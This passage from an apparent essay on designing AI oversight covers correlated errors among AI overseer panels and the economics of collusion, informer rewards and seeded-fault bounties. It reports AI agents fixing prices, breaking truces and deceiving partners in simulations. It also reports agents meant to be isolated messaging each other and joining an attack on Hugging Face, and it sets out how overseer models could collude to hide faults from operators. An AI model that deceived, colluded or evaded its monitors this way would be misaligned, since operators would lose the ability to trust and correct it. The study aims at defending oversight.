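When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help because the models make the same mistakes. Voting also didn't help because every model had an equal vote, though the weakest scored 57.7%. A panel of the strongest few might have done better, although Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2 gave much the same answers as Gemini.

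On about 43 questions, the majority was wrong but at least one model had the right answer. A vote discards that answer no matter how good the reasons for it are. A challenge could recover it, because the adjudicator examines the reasons and can accept an answer backed by one correct citation over an answer with 14 votes.

For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but some of the lone right answers are probably luck. If fifteen people guessed at random on four-option questions, 98.7% of the questions would get at least one right answer. Manrique and colleagues are therefore too generous when they say the collective "knows" the answer to every question that at least one model got right. A lucky guesser can't explain to an adjudicator why the majority is wrong.

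An adjudicator would also have to sort through many mistaken challenges. On 205 questions, at least one model was right and at least one was wrong, and the majority was already correct on about 162 of these. If every such disagreement went to the adjudicator, only about one in five would lead to a correction. The adjudicator could settle many of them by looking up the law, but it would have to check every source itself, because only about half the legal sources that models cited in their written answers were correct.

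Faults are much rarer in the case of 10,000 decisions a month, so most objections would be mistaken. When five overseers with a correlation of 0.391 decide by majority, they miss about seven faults under the beta-binomial model. At least one overseer objects to about six of these but is outvoted. Overseers also object unsuccessfully to about 910 sound decisions. With only 100 human reviews a month, the operator needs challengers who can tell which outvoted objections are worth pursuing.

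The answer key can be wrong too. There were five Colombian questions that no model answered correctly, and some of the hardest questions were flawed. Two depended on a document the models hadn't seen, and another included an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". A challenger might help an operator correct the answer key as well as the overseer.

### Separately written programs

Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority when the outputs differ. Engineers had often assumed that these programs would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with students at two American universities.

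The students wrote 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers accepted it. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a version that had already passed several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded more than 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of those cases.

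About half of the 45 faults in the code involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding made the results wrong in close cases. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in more than one order. Some parts of the problem were harder, and people who had never spoken to one another got them wrong in the same way. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification for these mistakes.

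This suggests that shared training data can't be the only reason AI models make similar mistakes. Even models trained on entirely different data would face the same hard cases. But Kohli found that item difficulty explained only a small part of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, at most about a third on any of the tests. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, which would miss cases that are easy for people but hard for models.

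Knight and Leveson objected to calculating the reliability of a multi-version system as if the versions failed independently. They tested one small program, and they say a system with more versions might still be reliable enough. Supporters of using several versions criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately.

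The original method was also expensive, because each extra version required paying another team of programmers. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports renewed interest now that language models can write the extra versions cheaply. But if the versions all come from one model, or from models that make similar errors, they are likely to share mistakes, as the human-written versions did.

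### What helps to reduce shared mistakes

Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's main test, errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same company than between models from different companies. The three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel of only the best model from each of the seven companies had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the original nine models.

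A different model is still usually a better second opinion than another copy of the same one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between the errors of two Qwen judges that differed only in the random seed used in training, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) looked at this in a task closer to everyday oversight. Models reviewed 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently all written by Claude Opus 4.6, with five planted errors in each. Two separate reviews by Claude together found 64 of the 150 errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85.

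This may be because GPT-5.4 was a better reviewer than Claude, rather than because it was a different model. On the 29 items with complete records, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair of Claude and GPT-5.4 found 82, a difference small enough to be chance. The two models also found 35 errors in common, compared with about 24 expected if their successes had been independent. A second model can therefore add something even when its errors overlap with the first model's. But it has to be good enough, and the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better on its own than Claude.

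Song's numbers need independent confirmation. A program scored whether each review had found a planted error, and nobody checked the scoring by hand. Song couldn't verify the records of Claude's reviews against the original output. The main comparison used one of the more favourable sets of runs. Across all the runs, the mixed pair found 45–57% of the errors, and two Claude reviews found 30–43%.

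In Kohli's experiments, rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the possible answers or adding some randomness left the panel at about 2.2 effective votes. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes also helped little. The reliable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one, even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights.

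Choosing models because they make different mistakes looks more promising. Li and colleagues began with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members, all ranked in the top six, with models ranked 15th or lower. This raised their measure of variety by 25% to 56% and improved accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The gain in accuracy is small, and the operator needs reliable ground truth to choose the replacements. Such models might be easier to find through an open market than by looking only at the top of a leaderboard.

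The operator can also use a different method of checking. If two models read a program and approve it, running the program may reveal a fault that both missed. The operator should choose a method for the mistakes it can catch, since a checker with a new design may still make the same errors. Goel and colleagues found preliminary signs that even language models with a different architecture, called Mamba, may not add much diversity. Knight and Leveson recommend learning from hardware engineers, who look for ways several components could fail together and then change the design to prevent them.

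People also make different mistakes from AI models, and Kohli's estimates suggest that a small human panel can provide more independent information than a large AI one. But people who judge independently can still be poor checkers. The paid testers in Anthropic's study missed most of the dangerous commands, so adding one of them to a strong overseer would help much less than adding a specialist with time to investigate. The operator should also record people's judgements before showing them the models' answers, because otherwise they may repeat the models' mistakes, as the deep funding jurors could.

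## Would competing models collude?

Overseers collude when they spare one another by not reporting faults they could report. This differs from sharing a blind spot, which makes them miss the same fault unintentionally. They may have an explicit deal, in which they or the companies running them agree to keep quiet about each other's misses. They may also hold back without an agreement because each has learned from repeated dealings that reporting a rival brings retaliation, which economists call tacit collusion. Copies of one model can stay silent even without a deal or fear of retaliation, because they respond alike to the same situation.

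Rewarding informers can break up a deal between models, and keeping reports anonymous can prevent retaliation, but neither helps much if 20 copies of a model all make the same choice.

### When silence pays

Suppose two companies run overseers for the same operator, and each gains b dollars a round as long as neither reports the other's missed faults. Either can end the arrangement by reporting it and collecting a single reward, R. A dollar in the next round is worth only δ (delta) of a dollar now, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. It is lower if the company is impatient or doubts that the arrangement will last. Staying silent for good is then worth

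b + δb + δ²b + … = b / (1 − δ)

so silence pays if b / (1 − δ) is at least R.

If b is $40 and δ is 0.95, silence is worth $800, so a $1,000 reward makes reporting the better choice. But the value of silence rises to $1,000 when δ is 0.96 and to $2,000 when δ is 0.98. An operator that keeps the same overseers for years may therefore need to offer much larger rewards than one that rotates them.

This calculation assumes that nobody else will report first. A single report ends the deal, however large the group. If each of the other members has an independent 1% chance of reporting in any round, silence in a group of n members is worth b / (1 − δ × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹).

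| Members of the deal | Value of silence to each |
|---|---|
| 2 | $672 |
| 5 | $457 |
| 20 | $186 |

In the group of 20, a $200 reward is enough to make reporting more profitable than staying silent. Members who realise this will also think the others are more likely to report, which makes silence even less profitable.

Using a variety of models helps prevent collusion because it fails if even one model is inclined to report it. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that 25 models playing economic games were similarly competent at competing but differed 48-fold in how much they cooperated. A model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. So choosing models from different developers may do more to prevent collusion than to prevent shared mistakes.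 However, these were games between players, and a model that rarely cooperates with a rival won't necessarily report it to an operator.

The dollar figures apply to pacts between companies. Whether a pact between the models holds depends on what their training and instructions lead them to pursue.

### What cartels teach about rewarding informers

Competition authorities use the same logic against human cartels. A company that reports its own cartel normally incriminates itself, so reporting leaves it worse off. A leniency programme waives the penalty for the first company to confess, so every member has reason to worry that another will confess first. The United States has had such a programme since 1978. In 1993 it made immunity automatic for the first company to come forward before an investigation began, if the company met certain conditions.

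The effect of these programmes is hard to measure because nobody can count the cartels that authorities never find. If authorities catch fewer cartels, there may be fewer of them or they may be hiding better. Nathan Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) examines the timing of US cases. Authorities discovered more cartels just after the 1993 reform and then fewer than before it. We would expect this pattern if the reform first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones, although other changes in enforcement could have contributed.

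Laboratory experiments avoid the counting problem because the researchers see every deal. In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues had people set prices in a market where they could form cartels. Leniency for informers led people to form fewer cartels but made the surviving ones more stable. When informers also received a reward, people reported cartels systematically and prices fell to the competitive level. This suggests that operators of AI overseers should pay informers as well as forgive them.

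An operator's contracts could promise that the first developer to report a pact would keep its contract and receive a bounty, while the others would lose theirs. That developer would need evidence, though. An explicit deal usually leaves messages that someone can hand over, but companies that have learned to leave each other alone without making a deal may have nothing to report.

### Deals that AI agents make and break

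Andon Labs, an AI safety company, tests how models behave in business by having them run simulated vending machines at the same location. The models can communicate with each other, and they have repeatedly done so to fix prices. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in one of these tests. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a contest between Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in which only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

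The agreements often didn't last. Reece (2026) recounts how GPT-5.6 Sol competed with Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 to sell drinks that each bought for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. After the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin for a chance to take its rivals' customers.

Opus 5 was a worse offender than Sol. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. At one point Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate US competition law, but later moved towards similar arrangements.

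These simulations support the claim that one defector can end a deal, but they are less reassuring about the models as overseers. Each of the 11 truces left the operator unprotected until it was broken. When the agents broke their promises, they did so to make more money, not to help anyone the cartel was harming. A model willing to deceive its partners for profit may be equally willing to deceive the operator. The operator has to make reporting the more profitable choice, but these simulations did not test a reward for reporting.

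### Restraint without an agreement

Even agents that can't communicate may learn to avoid competing. As *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts, Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning programs could learn to set prices above the competitive level. Those programs needed long training in the market. Language models are already trained when they enter it, which raised the question of whether they would do the same sooner.

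Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested for collusion by having two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. They instructed each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit and showed it the other's past prices. They didn't tell either agent to cooperate, or that its rival was also a computer program.

The agents soon settled on prices above the competitive level. Under one set of instructions, their combined profits were close to what a monopolist owning both firms would earn. A second set reminded the agents that pricing below a competitor usually brings more sales. Prices under that set were lower but still averaged 1.69, about halfway between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92.

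Some agents wrote in their plans that they wanted to avoid a price war. To test whether such concerns affected their prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. It set a price about 0.04 higher on average. A sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered the price by about the same amount. The researchers also cleared the agent's other notes each time, so the inserted sentence was not the only change.

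Agents also tended to cut their prices after a rival did, which is how firms in a tacit arrangement punish a defector. But the response was fairly weak. Under the instructions that led to the highest prices, a ten-cent cut by one firm was followed by a cut of about one cent by the other in the next round. Fear of retaliation therefore probably explains only part of the high prices.

A lower δ makes restraint less attractive in the condition for silence. Fish and colleagues tried to lower it by telling the agents that earlier profit is always better than later profit. The average price barely moved, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. An operator therefore can't rely on telling models to disregard the future. Giving an overseer one case at a time, with no memory of earlier ones, would probably work better because it removes the future dealings.

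The behaviour has persisted in models newer than GPT-4. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, and prices averaged 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. They also report the tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models. Asking a model about its intentions is no safeguard, since GPT-4 told the researchers that it would not help them collude.

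Giving the agents different instructions weakened the restraint but didn't end it. When one GPT-4 agent had the high-price instructions and the other had the reminder about undercutting, both still charged more than the competitive price. The agent with the reminder charged less and earned more than its rival. The agent with the high-price instructions charged less than it did when both agents had those instructions. This is weak evidence in favour of variety, though the same model played both sides.

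Overseers could also avoid competing by dividing up the work. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that language-model agents selling several products split the market between them. Similarly, one oversight company might challenge only decisions about software and another only decisions about payments, each ignoring what the other missed. An operator might mistake this for harmless specialisation.

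Retaliation is easy in these pricing experiments because everyone sees every price. Anonymous reporting makes retaliation harder when there are many overseers and outside challengers, because an overseer whose mistake is reported can't tell whom to punish. Anonymity doesn't help when there are only two overseers, since each knows that the other must have made the report.

### Copies that make the same choice

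Copies of one model can act together without having dealt with each other before. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measured how often two players gave the same answer to questions such as "name a city" or "name a colour". The study tested 301 people and 16 models in November 2025. Some players only had to give a valid answer, others were offered a reward for matching an unseen partner, and the rest were offered one for differing. The people could win a real dollar, while the models were only told about a reward in their instructions.

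| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

When asked for any positive number, the models chose 1 about 6% of the time, but they chose it 79% of the time when they had to match a partner without communicating. They could therefore work out which answer a partner was likely to choose, rather than just repeat their own favourite. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy or a person made little difference to the results on average.

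This result shows that models can find a common choice more easily than people can, which would help them keep to an unspoken arrangement. Different models matched less often than copies of the same model did, but more often than people. The matching is not evidence of collusion, because nobody loses when two models both choose the number 1.

The last row of the table suggests that if an operator pays several copies of a model to look for faults in different places, they will often pick the same place. Making the models' answers more random helped them choose differently, but people were still better at this, even when the models were at extreme settings.

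Suppose an operator offers a reward to anyone who reports a pact among 20 overseers, and each overseer has a 5% chance of accepting. The chance that at least one will report is 64% if they decide independently, but only 5% if they are copies that always decide alike. An operator should therefore count such copies as one possible informer.

Sharing the reward gives copies even less reason to report. If all 20 report at once and split $1,000, each receives $50, while silence is worth $800 in the earlier example. The operator can make copies less alike by giving them different information, tools and tasks, but using a different model is safer.

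### Can an operator prevent collusion among very capable systems?

In 2022 the engineer Eric Drexler argued that an operator can avoid collusion even among many superintelligent systems. Researchers had been dismissing promising ways to use AI for safety because they expected capable AIs to work together against people. Drexler thought they had assumed this without stating the conditions under which it would happen.

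*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates the argument and asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for a self-interested superintelligent AI. It focuses on systems that answer questions and have no further goals, and argues that collusion becomes harder as the systems differ more in knowledge, abilities and roles.

Suppose one AI designs a power station and ten others look for dangerous flaws. A deliberately flawed design passes only if every critic able to see the flaw stays silent. Each of them must recognise that there is a plan, guess what the others will do and prefer the plan's success to the reward for exposing it. This is hard to coordinate if the critics have different information and have never dealt with one another. The operator doesn't have to trust any particular critic, as long as at least one of those able to see the flaw reports it.

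Drexler also objects to treating every highly capable system as a being with lasting goals. A system can be extremely good at a limited job, such as planning or finding weaknesses in a design, without having goals that outlast it. He points out that language models learn to predict text and can imitate agents without having an agent's goals. That argument is weaker for models that developers have since trained to pursue tasks over many steps, as the vending-machine simulations suggest.

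Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading critic of this approach, replies that if 20 entities much smarter than us can all do better by cooperating, it is overconfident to think we can arrange for them not to. They may find a strategy we haven't considered. Each could work out how the others are likely to reason, then cooperate if it expects enough cooperation in return. This doesn't require communication or repeated interaction, so preventing both wouldn't stop it. People couldn't cooperate with them in this way, because we can't predict the AIs' reasoning well enough to know when to trust them.

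If this is right, the condition b / (1 − δ) ≥ R is no longer enough to determine whether the models would collude, because R is calculated as if one member could report without changing what the others do. An AI that expects the others to reason exactly as it does may conclude that they will make the same choice it makes. It then compares everyone reporting with everyone staying silent, much as identical copies would.

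Giving the AIs opposing goals doesn't necessarily prevent collusion. Suppose two AIs each want sole control of some resource, and people will shut both down if they discover a plot. An AI that values control at 1 and being shut down at 0 would rather join the plot and toss a coin for the resource, which is worth 0.5, than expose the plot and be shut down. To rule out every such bargain, the AIs' values would have to be exact opposites across all outcomes. Yudkowsky doubts that current training methods can set a model's goals that precisely.

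An operator could make exposure of the plot more likely by promising to keep the first AI that reveals it and shut down only the others. This leniency programme works only if the AIs believe the promise and value what it offers. In the same example, an informer would need a reward it values at more than 0.5, and an operator that can't tell what an AI values won't know how much to offer.

Drexler answers that dismissing a promising approach requires something close to a theorem, with explicit assumptions. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a formal proof. He accepts that some possible group of 20 superintelligences would include a defector, but questions whether the methods developers actually use would produce such a group. He also accepts that developers might keep weaker systems from cooperating, but doubts that those systems could protect the world from stronger ones built soon afterwards. Drexler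 thinks they could, by helping people build defences before the stronger systems arrive.

Yudkowsky also objects to having AIs watch one another because an AI that has to detect deception must learn how other minds work and how they deceive. He would rather build systems that never think about such things. That may be possible for an AI that only designs machines, but hardly for an overseer whose job is to notice when an agent is misleading its user.

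Some people who accept Drexler's argument for a large, carefully designed group of systems still expect collusion between two superintelligent systems with few restrictions, such as the two sides in a debate. They prefer methods in which an untrusted AI can affect how fast a calculation runs but not whether its answer is correct. For example, an AI might suggest where a program should search first, while the program proves that it hasn't missed a better solution. A bad suggestion then only slows the search.

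The disagreement is mostly about AIs that can predict one another's choices far better than today's models. For current overseers, the more immediate difficulty is maintaining the separation that Drexler's argument relies on. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and 700 had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the agents as coordinating their work over several days.

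The agents all came from one developer, so the incident doesn't show that rival developers' models would cooperate, but operators do need to check for communication even where they have tried to prevent it. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (*Distributional AGI Safety*, 2025) recommend running markets of AI agents in a controlled environment, separate from the open internet, with monitoring and regulation as further layers of defence. They list collusion as a risk and expect no single measure to be enough. The layers give strong protection only if they tend to fail for different reasons, which an operator can't assume if the monitors are copies of the agents.

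### Making a pact harder to keep

The possible colluders on a fixed panel are known in advance. If the panel has five models, they can hide a fault as long as all five stay silent. Collusion is harder when outsiders can also challenge decisions, because anyone who can see the decisions might later find the fault, and the five can't include everyone in their pact. The guarantee that Collina and colleagues proved for a user with several biased advisers assumes that the advisers don't collude, so an operator relying on it has good reason to let outsiders challenge decisions.

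The operator can also plant faulty decisions to test whether an overseer is holding back objections to a rival. It shows the overseer some of these decisions with the name of the model that approved them and similar ones with the name removed. Suppose the overseer objects to 90% of the decisions with no name but only 60% of those that carry a particular rival's name. With enough cases to rule out chance, that gap is evidence that it is sparing the rival, even if the two have never exchanged a message. An overseer that misses the same faults with or without the name more likely has a blind spot, which a bigger reward for reporting won't fix.

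## What it takes to pay outsiders to look for faults

Overseers find it harder to keep a pact when outsiders can check their decisions, but only if some outsiders do. A challenger has to decide whether to spend time checking decisions that are probably sound and, if something looks suspicious, whether to report it. Both choices depend on the reward, the deposit and how rare faults are.

### When a report is worth filing

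Suppose a challenger already suspects a fault. Writing up the evidence costs c, the reward is R and the deposit is D. If q is the chance that the adjudicator upholds the report, the average gain from filing is

qR − (1 − q)D − c

This is positive when

q > (D + c) / (R + D)

With a reward of $1,000, a deposit of $200 and a filing cost of $40, the threshold is 240 / 1,200, or 20%, so a challenger should report anything with a higher chance of success than that.

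Without the deposit, the threshold would be only 0.04, so the weakest reports worth filing would fail 24 times out of 25. In the case of 10,000 decisions a month, the human reviewers can handle at most nine mistaken reports for every correct one. A deposit of about $67 raises the threshold to 0.1, which keeps the reports within that limit as long as challengers judge their chances accurately.

A larger reward makes weaker reports worth filing. At $2,000, with the same $200 deposit, the threshold falls to 0.11, and the operator would have to raise the deposit to $450 to bring the threshold back to 0.2. A deposit that large may keep out people who are probably right but can't afford to lose the money. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) proposes protecting reviewers without judging the content of submissions. The institution scores each submission by features it can count, caps the total it will review,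 and could make anyone who exceeds the cap wait. Submitters would then give up time instead of money, but a good report would wait as long as a bad one of the same size.

The threshold for filing a report depends on whether the adjudicator will agree with it. If juries tend to reject a certain kind of correct report, challengers will stop filing it.

### When a search is worth starting

Most challengers start with no particular suspicion. A search pays when

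fault rate × skill × R > cost of checking one item

A challenger's skill is the chance of recognising a fault when checking a faulty item. In the 10,000-decision case, one overseer leaves 10 faults among the 9,415 decisions it approves. If a challenger has 50% skill and each check costs $0.50, the reward per fault found must be about $940 to cover the cost of checking. Checking every approved decision would cost about $4,700 and find five faults on average.

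The $1,000 reward in the earlier example is therefore enough only if we ignore the cost of reporting. If the adjudicator upholds 90% of the challenger's reports, each fault found brings in an average of $840 after filing costs and lost deposits, so the reward would have to be about $1,110. The remaining figures in this section leave out these costs, so they are minimums.

The price of a check matters even more. A check by an AI model might cost fifty cents, but ten minutes of a specialist's time at $150 an hour costs $25, which would raise the necessary reward to about $47,000. For routine decisions, challengers will probably have to search with AI and have people check only what it flags.

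Suppose the operator adds a second overseer, and either one can block a decision. The table compares two overseers that err independently with two whose errors are as correlated as those of Kohli's average pair.

| Overseers | Faults among approved decisions | Reward needed per fault | Faults found by checking everything | Cost of checking everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 in 9,415 | $940 | 5 | $4,710 |
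| Two, correlated errors | 4.5 in 9,123 | $2,020 | 2.3 | $4,560 |
| Two, independent errors | 1 in 8,936 | $8,940 | 0.5 | $4,470 |

Better oversight makes outside checking more expensive per fault found, because each search costs about the same but finds fewer faults. The operator is still better off with fewer faults, but a $1,000 reward that was barely enough to attract a challenger when there was one overseer will attract nobody after the operator adds a second. Whether to raise the reward depends on how much harm a fault does. If each fault costs the operator $1,500, finding one is worth paying $940 for, but not $2,020.

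A panel's objections can lower challengers' search costs by showing where faults are likely to be, even when the panel outvotes the member that was right. In the earlier panel of five correlated overseers, about six of the roughly 916 decisions approved over an objection were faulty. If the operator publishes the objections, a challenger who checks only these decisions needs a reward of about $150.

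### Paying people to supervise accurate AI

Employers have the same problem with their own staff. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that the more reliable an AI becomes, the more a company has to pay people to keep checking it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. A company facing it may reasonably delay adopting the AI, accept its occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable one that keeps people alert.

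Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. In their model, a worker receives an AI's answer and decides how much effort to put into checking it. The employer can't see the effort, so it pays according to whether the final answers are right. If pay rises in proportion to the number of right answers, then as the AI's error rate p falls, the expected payment needed to maintain any given effort grows at least as fast as 1/p.

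This is because the worker also gets paid for answers the AI got right. Suppose the operator in our example pays an employee a fixed sum for each approved decision that turns out to be correct. Checking a decision raises the chance that it is correct by only 5 in 9,415, so to make a $0.50 check worthwhile for the employee, the operator must pay about $940 per correct decision, or almost $8.9 million a month.

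Cleverer pay rules help, but Yin and colleagues show that the required pay still grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer. This holds for any rule that depends only on accuracy, including random spot checks and comparisons between workers. For a worker who values every dollar equally, the required pay grows at least in proportion to log(1/p), where p is the AI's error rate. If that rate falls from one in 100 to one in 10,000, this lower bound doubles, while the bound for proportional pay rises a hundredfold.

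A bounty avoids the $8.9 million bill because the operator pays only for corrections. The reward rises as faults become rarer, but the operator pays it less often, so the total stays near $4,700. The challenger takes on the risk instead, since someone who spends $500 checking 1,000 of the 9,415 decisions has about a 58% chance of finding nothing.

### Planting faults for challengers to find

An operator can reduce that risk by planting faults and paying the same reward for them as for real ones. If it adds 50 planted faults to the approved decisions, the 9,465 items contain 60 faults, and the reward needed falls from about $940 to about $158. After 1,000 checks, an outsider has only about a 4% chance of having found nothing.

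Planting faults makes the challenger's income steadier, but the total payment hardly changes. A challenger who checks everything finds about 30 faults and earns about $4,700. Because the operator planted 25 of them, it still pays roughly $940 for each real fault.

Seeding faults also keeps challengers motivated as the overseers improve. With the two correlated overseers, 50 seeded faults cut the reward from $2,020 to about $168, close to the reward with one overseer. Yin and colleagues get the same result for workers. If the employer deliberately makes the AI wrong on some tasks and pays a bonus for correcting it, the worker's effort depends on the share of those tasks and the size of the bonus, no matter how rarely the AI errs on its own. In their simplest example, doubling the share of planted tasks has the same effect as doubling the bonus.

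Yin and colleagues tested a system that combined planted tasks with a method for choosing which items people should label. To reach the same precision as the alternatives, it needed about 80% less money on survey data and about 70% less on protein data. But they calculated how hard workers would try from a formula rather than observing real people, so the savings depend on that formula being right.

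Seeded faults also let the operator estimate how many real ones remain. If challengers find 25 of the 50 seeded faults and five real ones, they are catching about half, which suggests that another five real faults remain. Without seeding, the operator couldn't tell whether five reports covered nearly all of the real faults or almost none. The estimate will be too low if the seeded faults are easier to spot than the real ones.

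Yin and colleagues suggest planting mistakes either by altering the AI's answers or by reusing real mistakes that people have already corrected. Altered answers are easy to produce in large numbers, while old mistakes look more natural but may be scarce. The operator must also prevent planted decisions from taking effect and keep the list of them secret. In our example, anyone who obtained the list could claim about $7,900 without checking any decisions.

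### The verifier's dilemma

Blockchain designers had the same idea earlier. At the time, "miners" maintained Ethereum by racing to add the next block of transactions for a reward. They were also supposed to check one another's blocks, but nobody paid them for it. A miner who stopped to check could fall behind, while one who didn't might build on an invalid block and earn nothing. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, call this the verifier's dilemma and blame it for a split in Bitcoin's blockchain in July 2015.

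Their system, Truebit, lets a user pay someone to run a calculation that is too large for the blockchain. Anyone can challenge the answer, and the two sides settle the dispute much as in Canetti and colleagues' method. Teutsch and Reitwießner point out that paying people to check doesn't ensure that they check properly, and that a reward for finding errors attracts nobody if errors are unlikely. They credit Buterin and another Ethereum researcher, Vlad Zamfir, with the idea of solving this by introducing errors on purpose.

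Truebit requires the person doing the calculation to publish a wrong answer about once in every 1,000 tasks. That person first commits to two sealed answers, one right and one wrong, and then learns from a random number which to reveal. The checkers learn whether the error was forced only after they have decided whether to challenge, so they can't save their effort for the tasks that carry a prize. The prize has to cover all the checks that find nothing, so if a check costs $0.50, the prize must be at least $500.

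Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that, to fund constant checking under this scheme, users would have to pay a tax of 5 to 50 times the cost of the calculation itself. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) replaces the prize draw with several chosen solvers who, unlike checkers, must each submit an answer. Outsiders may still challenge the result.

The dilemma returned with optimistic rollups, which process transactions away from the main blockchain and then post the results to it. The results stand unless someone proves them wrong during a challenge period. Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, models the people who are supposed to watch for fraud. They risk a deposit on every challenge and earn nothing if no errors ever occur. Landis concludes that these incentives don't produce the behaviour the systems rely on.

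Watchers can shirk in several ways. *Proof of Diligence* (2024) warns that they may submit arbitrary answers if nobody verifies their work, or drop out when checking costs more than it earns. They may also leave the job to one another. According to *Looking for Attention* (2025), watchers have little or no contact with the blockchain while there is no fraud. A system with no challenges could therefore have honest operators and alert watchers, or no watchers at all. The paper proposes testing watchers at random to tell the difference.

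*Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022) describes a similar measure at Arbitrum, a rollup where watchers face a penalty if they don't keep checking. It also suggests that businesses that use a rollup may watch it to protect their own money, though constant checking can still be unprofitable. Similarly, a customer who stands to lose $5,000 from a faulty AI decision may not need a bounty to check it, but must be able to see the decision.

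These papers mostly reason about what profit-seeking watchers would do. Their arguments are a good reason for an AI operator to test whether challengers are active, but they don't show how many people watch any particular system.

### When several challengers want the same reward

Paying only the first person to report a fault makes searching riskier for everyone. In the table, each challenger checks all 9,415 decisions at the same speed, has 50% skill and misses faults independently of the others.

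| Challengers | Faults found, out of 10 | Reward needed per fault | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | $940 | $4,710 |
| 2 | 7.5 | $1,260 | $9,420 |
| 3 | 8.75 | $1,610 | $14,120 |
| 5 | 9.7 | $2,430 | $23,540 |

At a reward of $1,000, one challenger makes a small profit, but two would both lose money. A bounty open to thousands of people may therefore support only one thorough searcher, and each person may stay away because they think someone else has started. If two challengers use the same model and find the same faults, the reward has to be about $1,880 to support both, and the operator gets nothing extra for it. Letting challengers reserve separate batches would avoid duplicated work, but each batch would then depend on one searcher's skill.

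Dividing the reward equally among everyone who reports the same fault encourages people to file under several names. Truebit discourages this by halving the total for each additional challenge. A $1,000 prize shrinks to $500 if there are two challenges and $250 if there are three. Someone with one rival gets $250 by filing once but about $167 by filing under two names.

The halving rule also hurts honest challengers. Teutsch and Reitwießner describe an attacker who finds a forced error and challenges it 100 times, wiping out everyone's prize. After the other checkers give up, the attacker gets a wrong answer accepted. As a defence, they have checkers choose tasks at random. If honest checkers average five per task, the chance that at least one checks any given task is above 99%. An operator that verifies its challengers' identities can instead forbid multiple accounts.

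Copying is another threat, because someone who sees a rival's report can file the same one without doing any work. Truebit keeps challenges sealed until the deadline. An AI operator could likewise keep reports private and pay whoever filed first.

### Creating faults and holding them back

A large reward can make it profitable for people to create the faults they report. In an example from Teutsch and Reitwießner, a person could lose a deposit of 10 ether (Ethereum's currency) by submitting a wrong answer, then challenge it under another name and collect an average of 1,000 ether. Truebit therefore requires deposits larger than the expected prize. If the system did not force the error, challengers receive at most half of the cheat's deposit, so people who challenge their own wrong answers always lose money.

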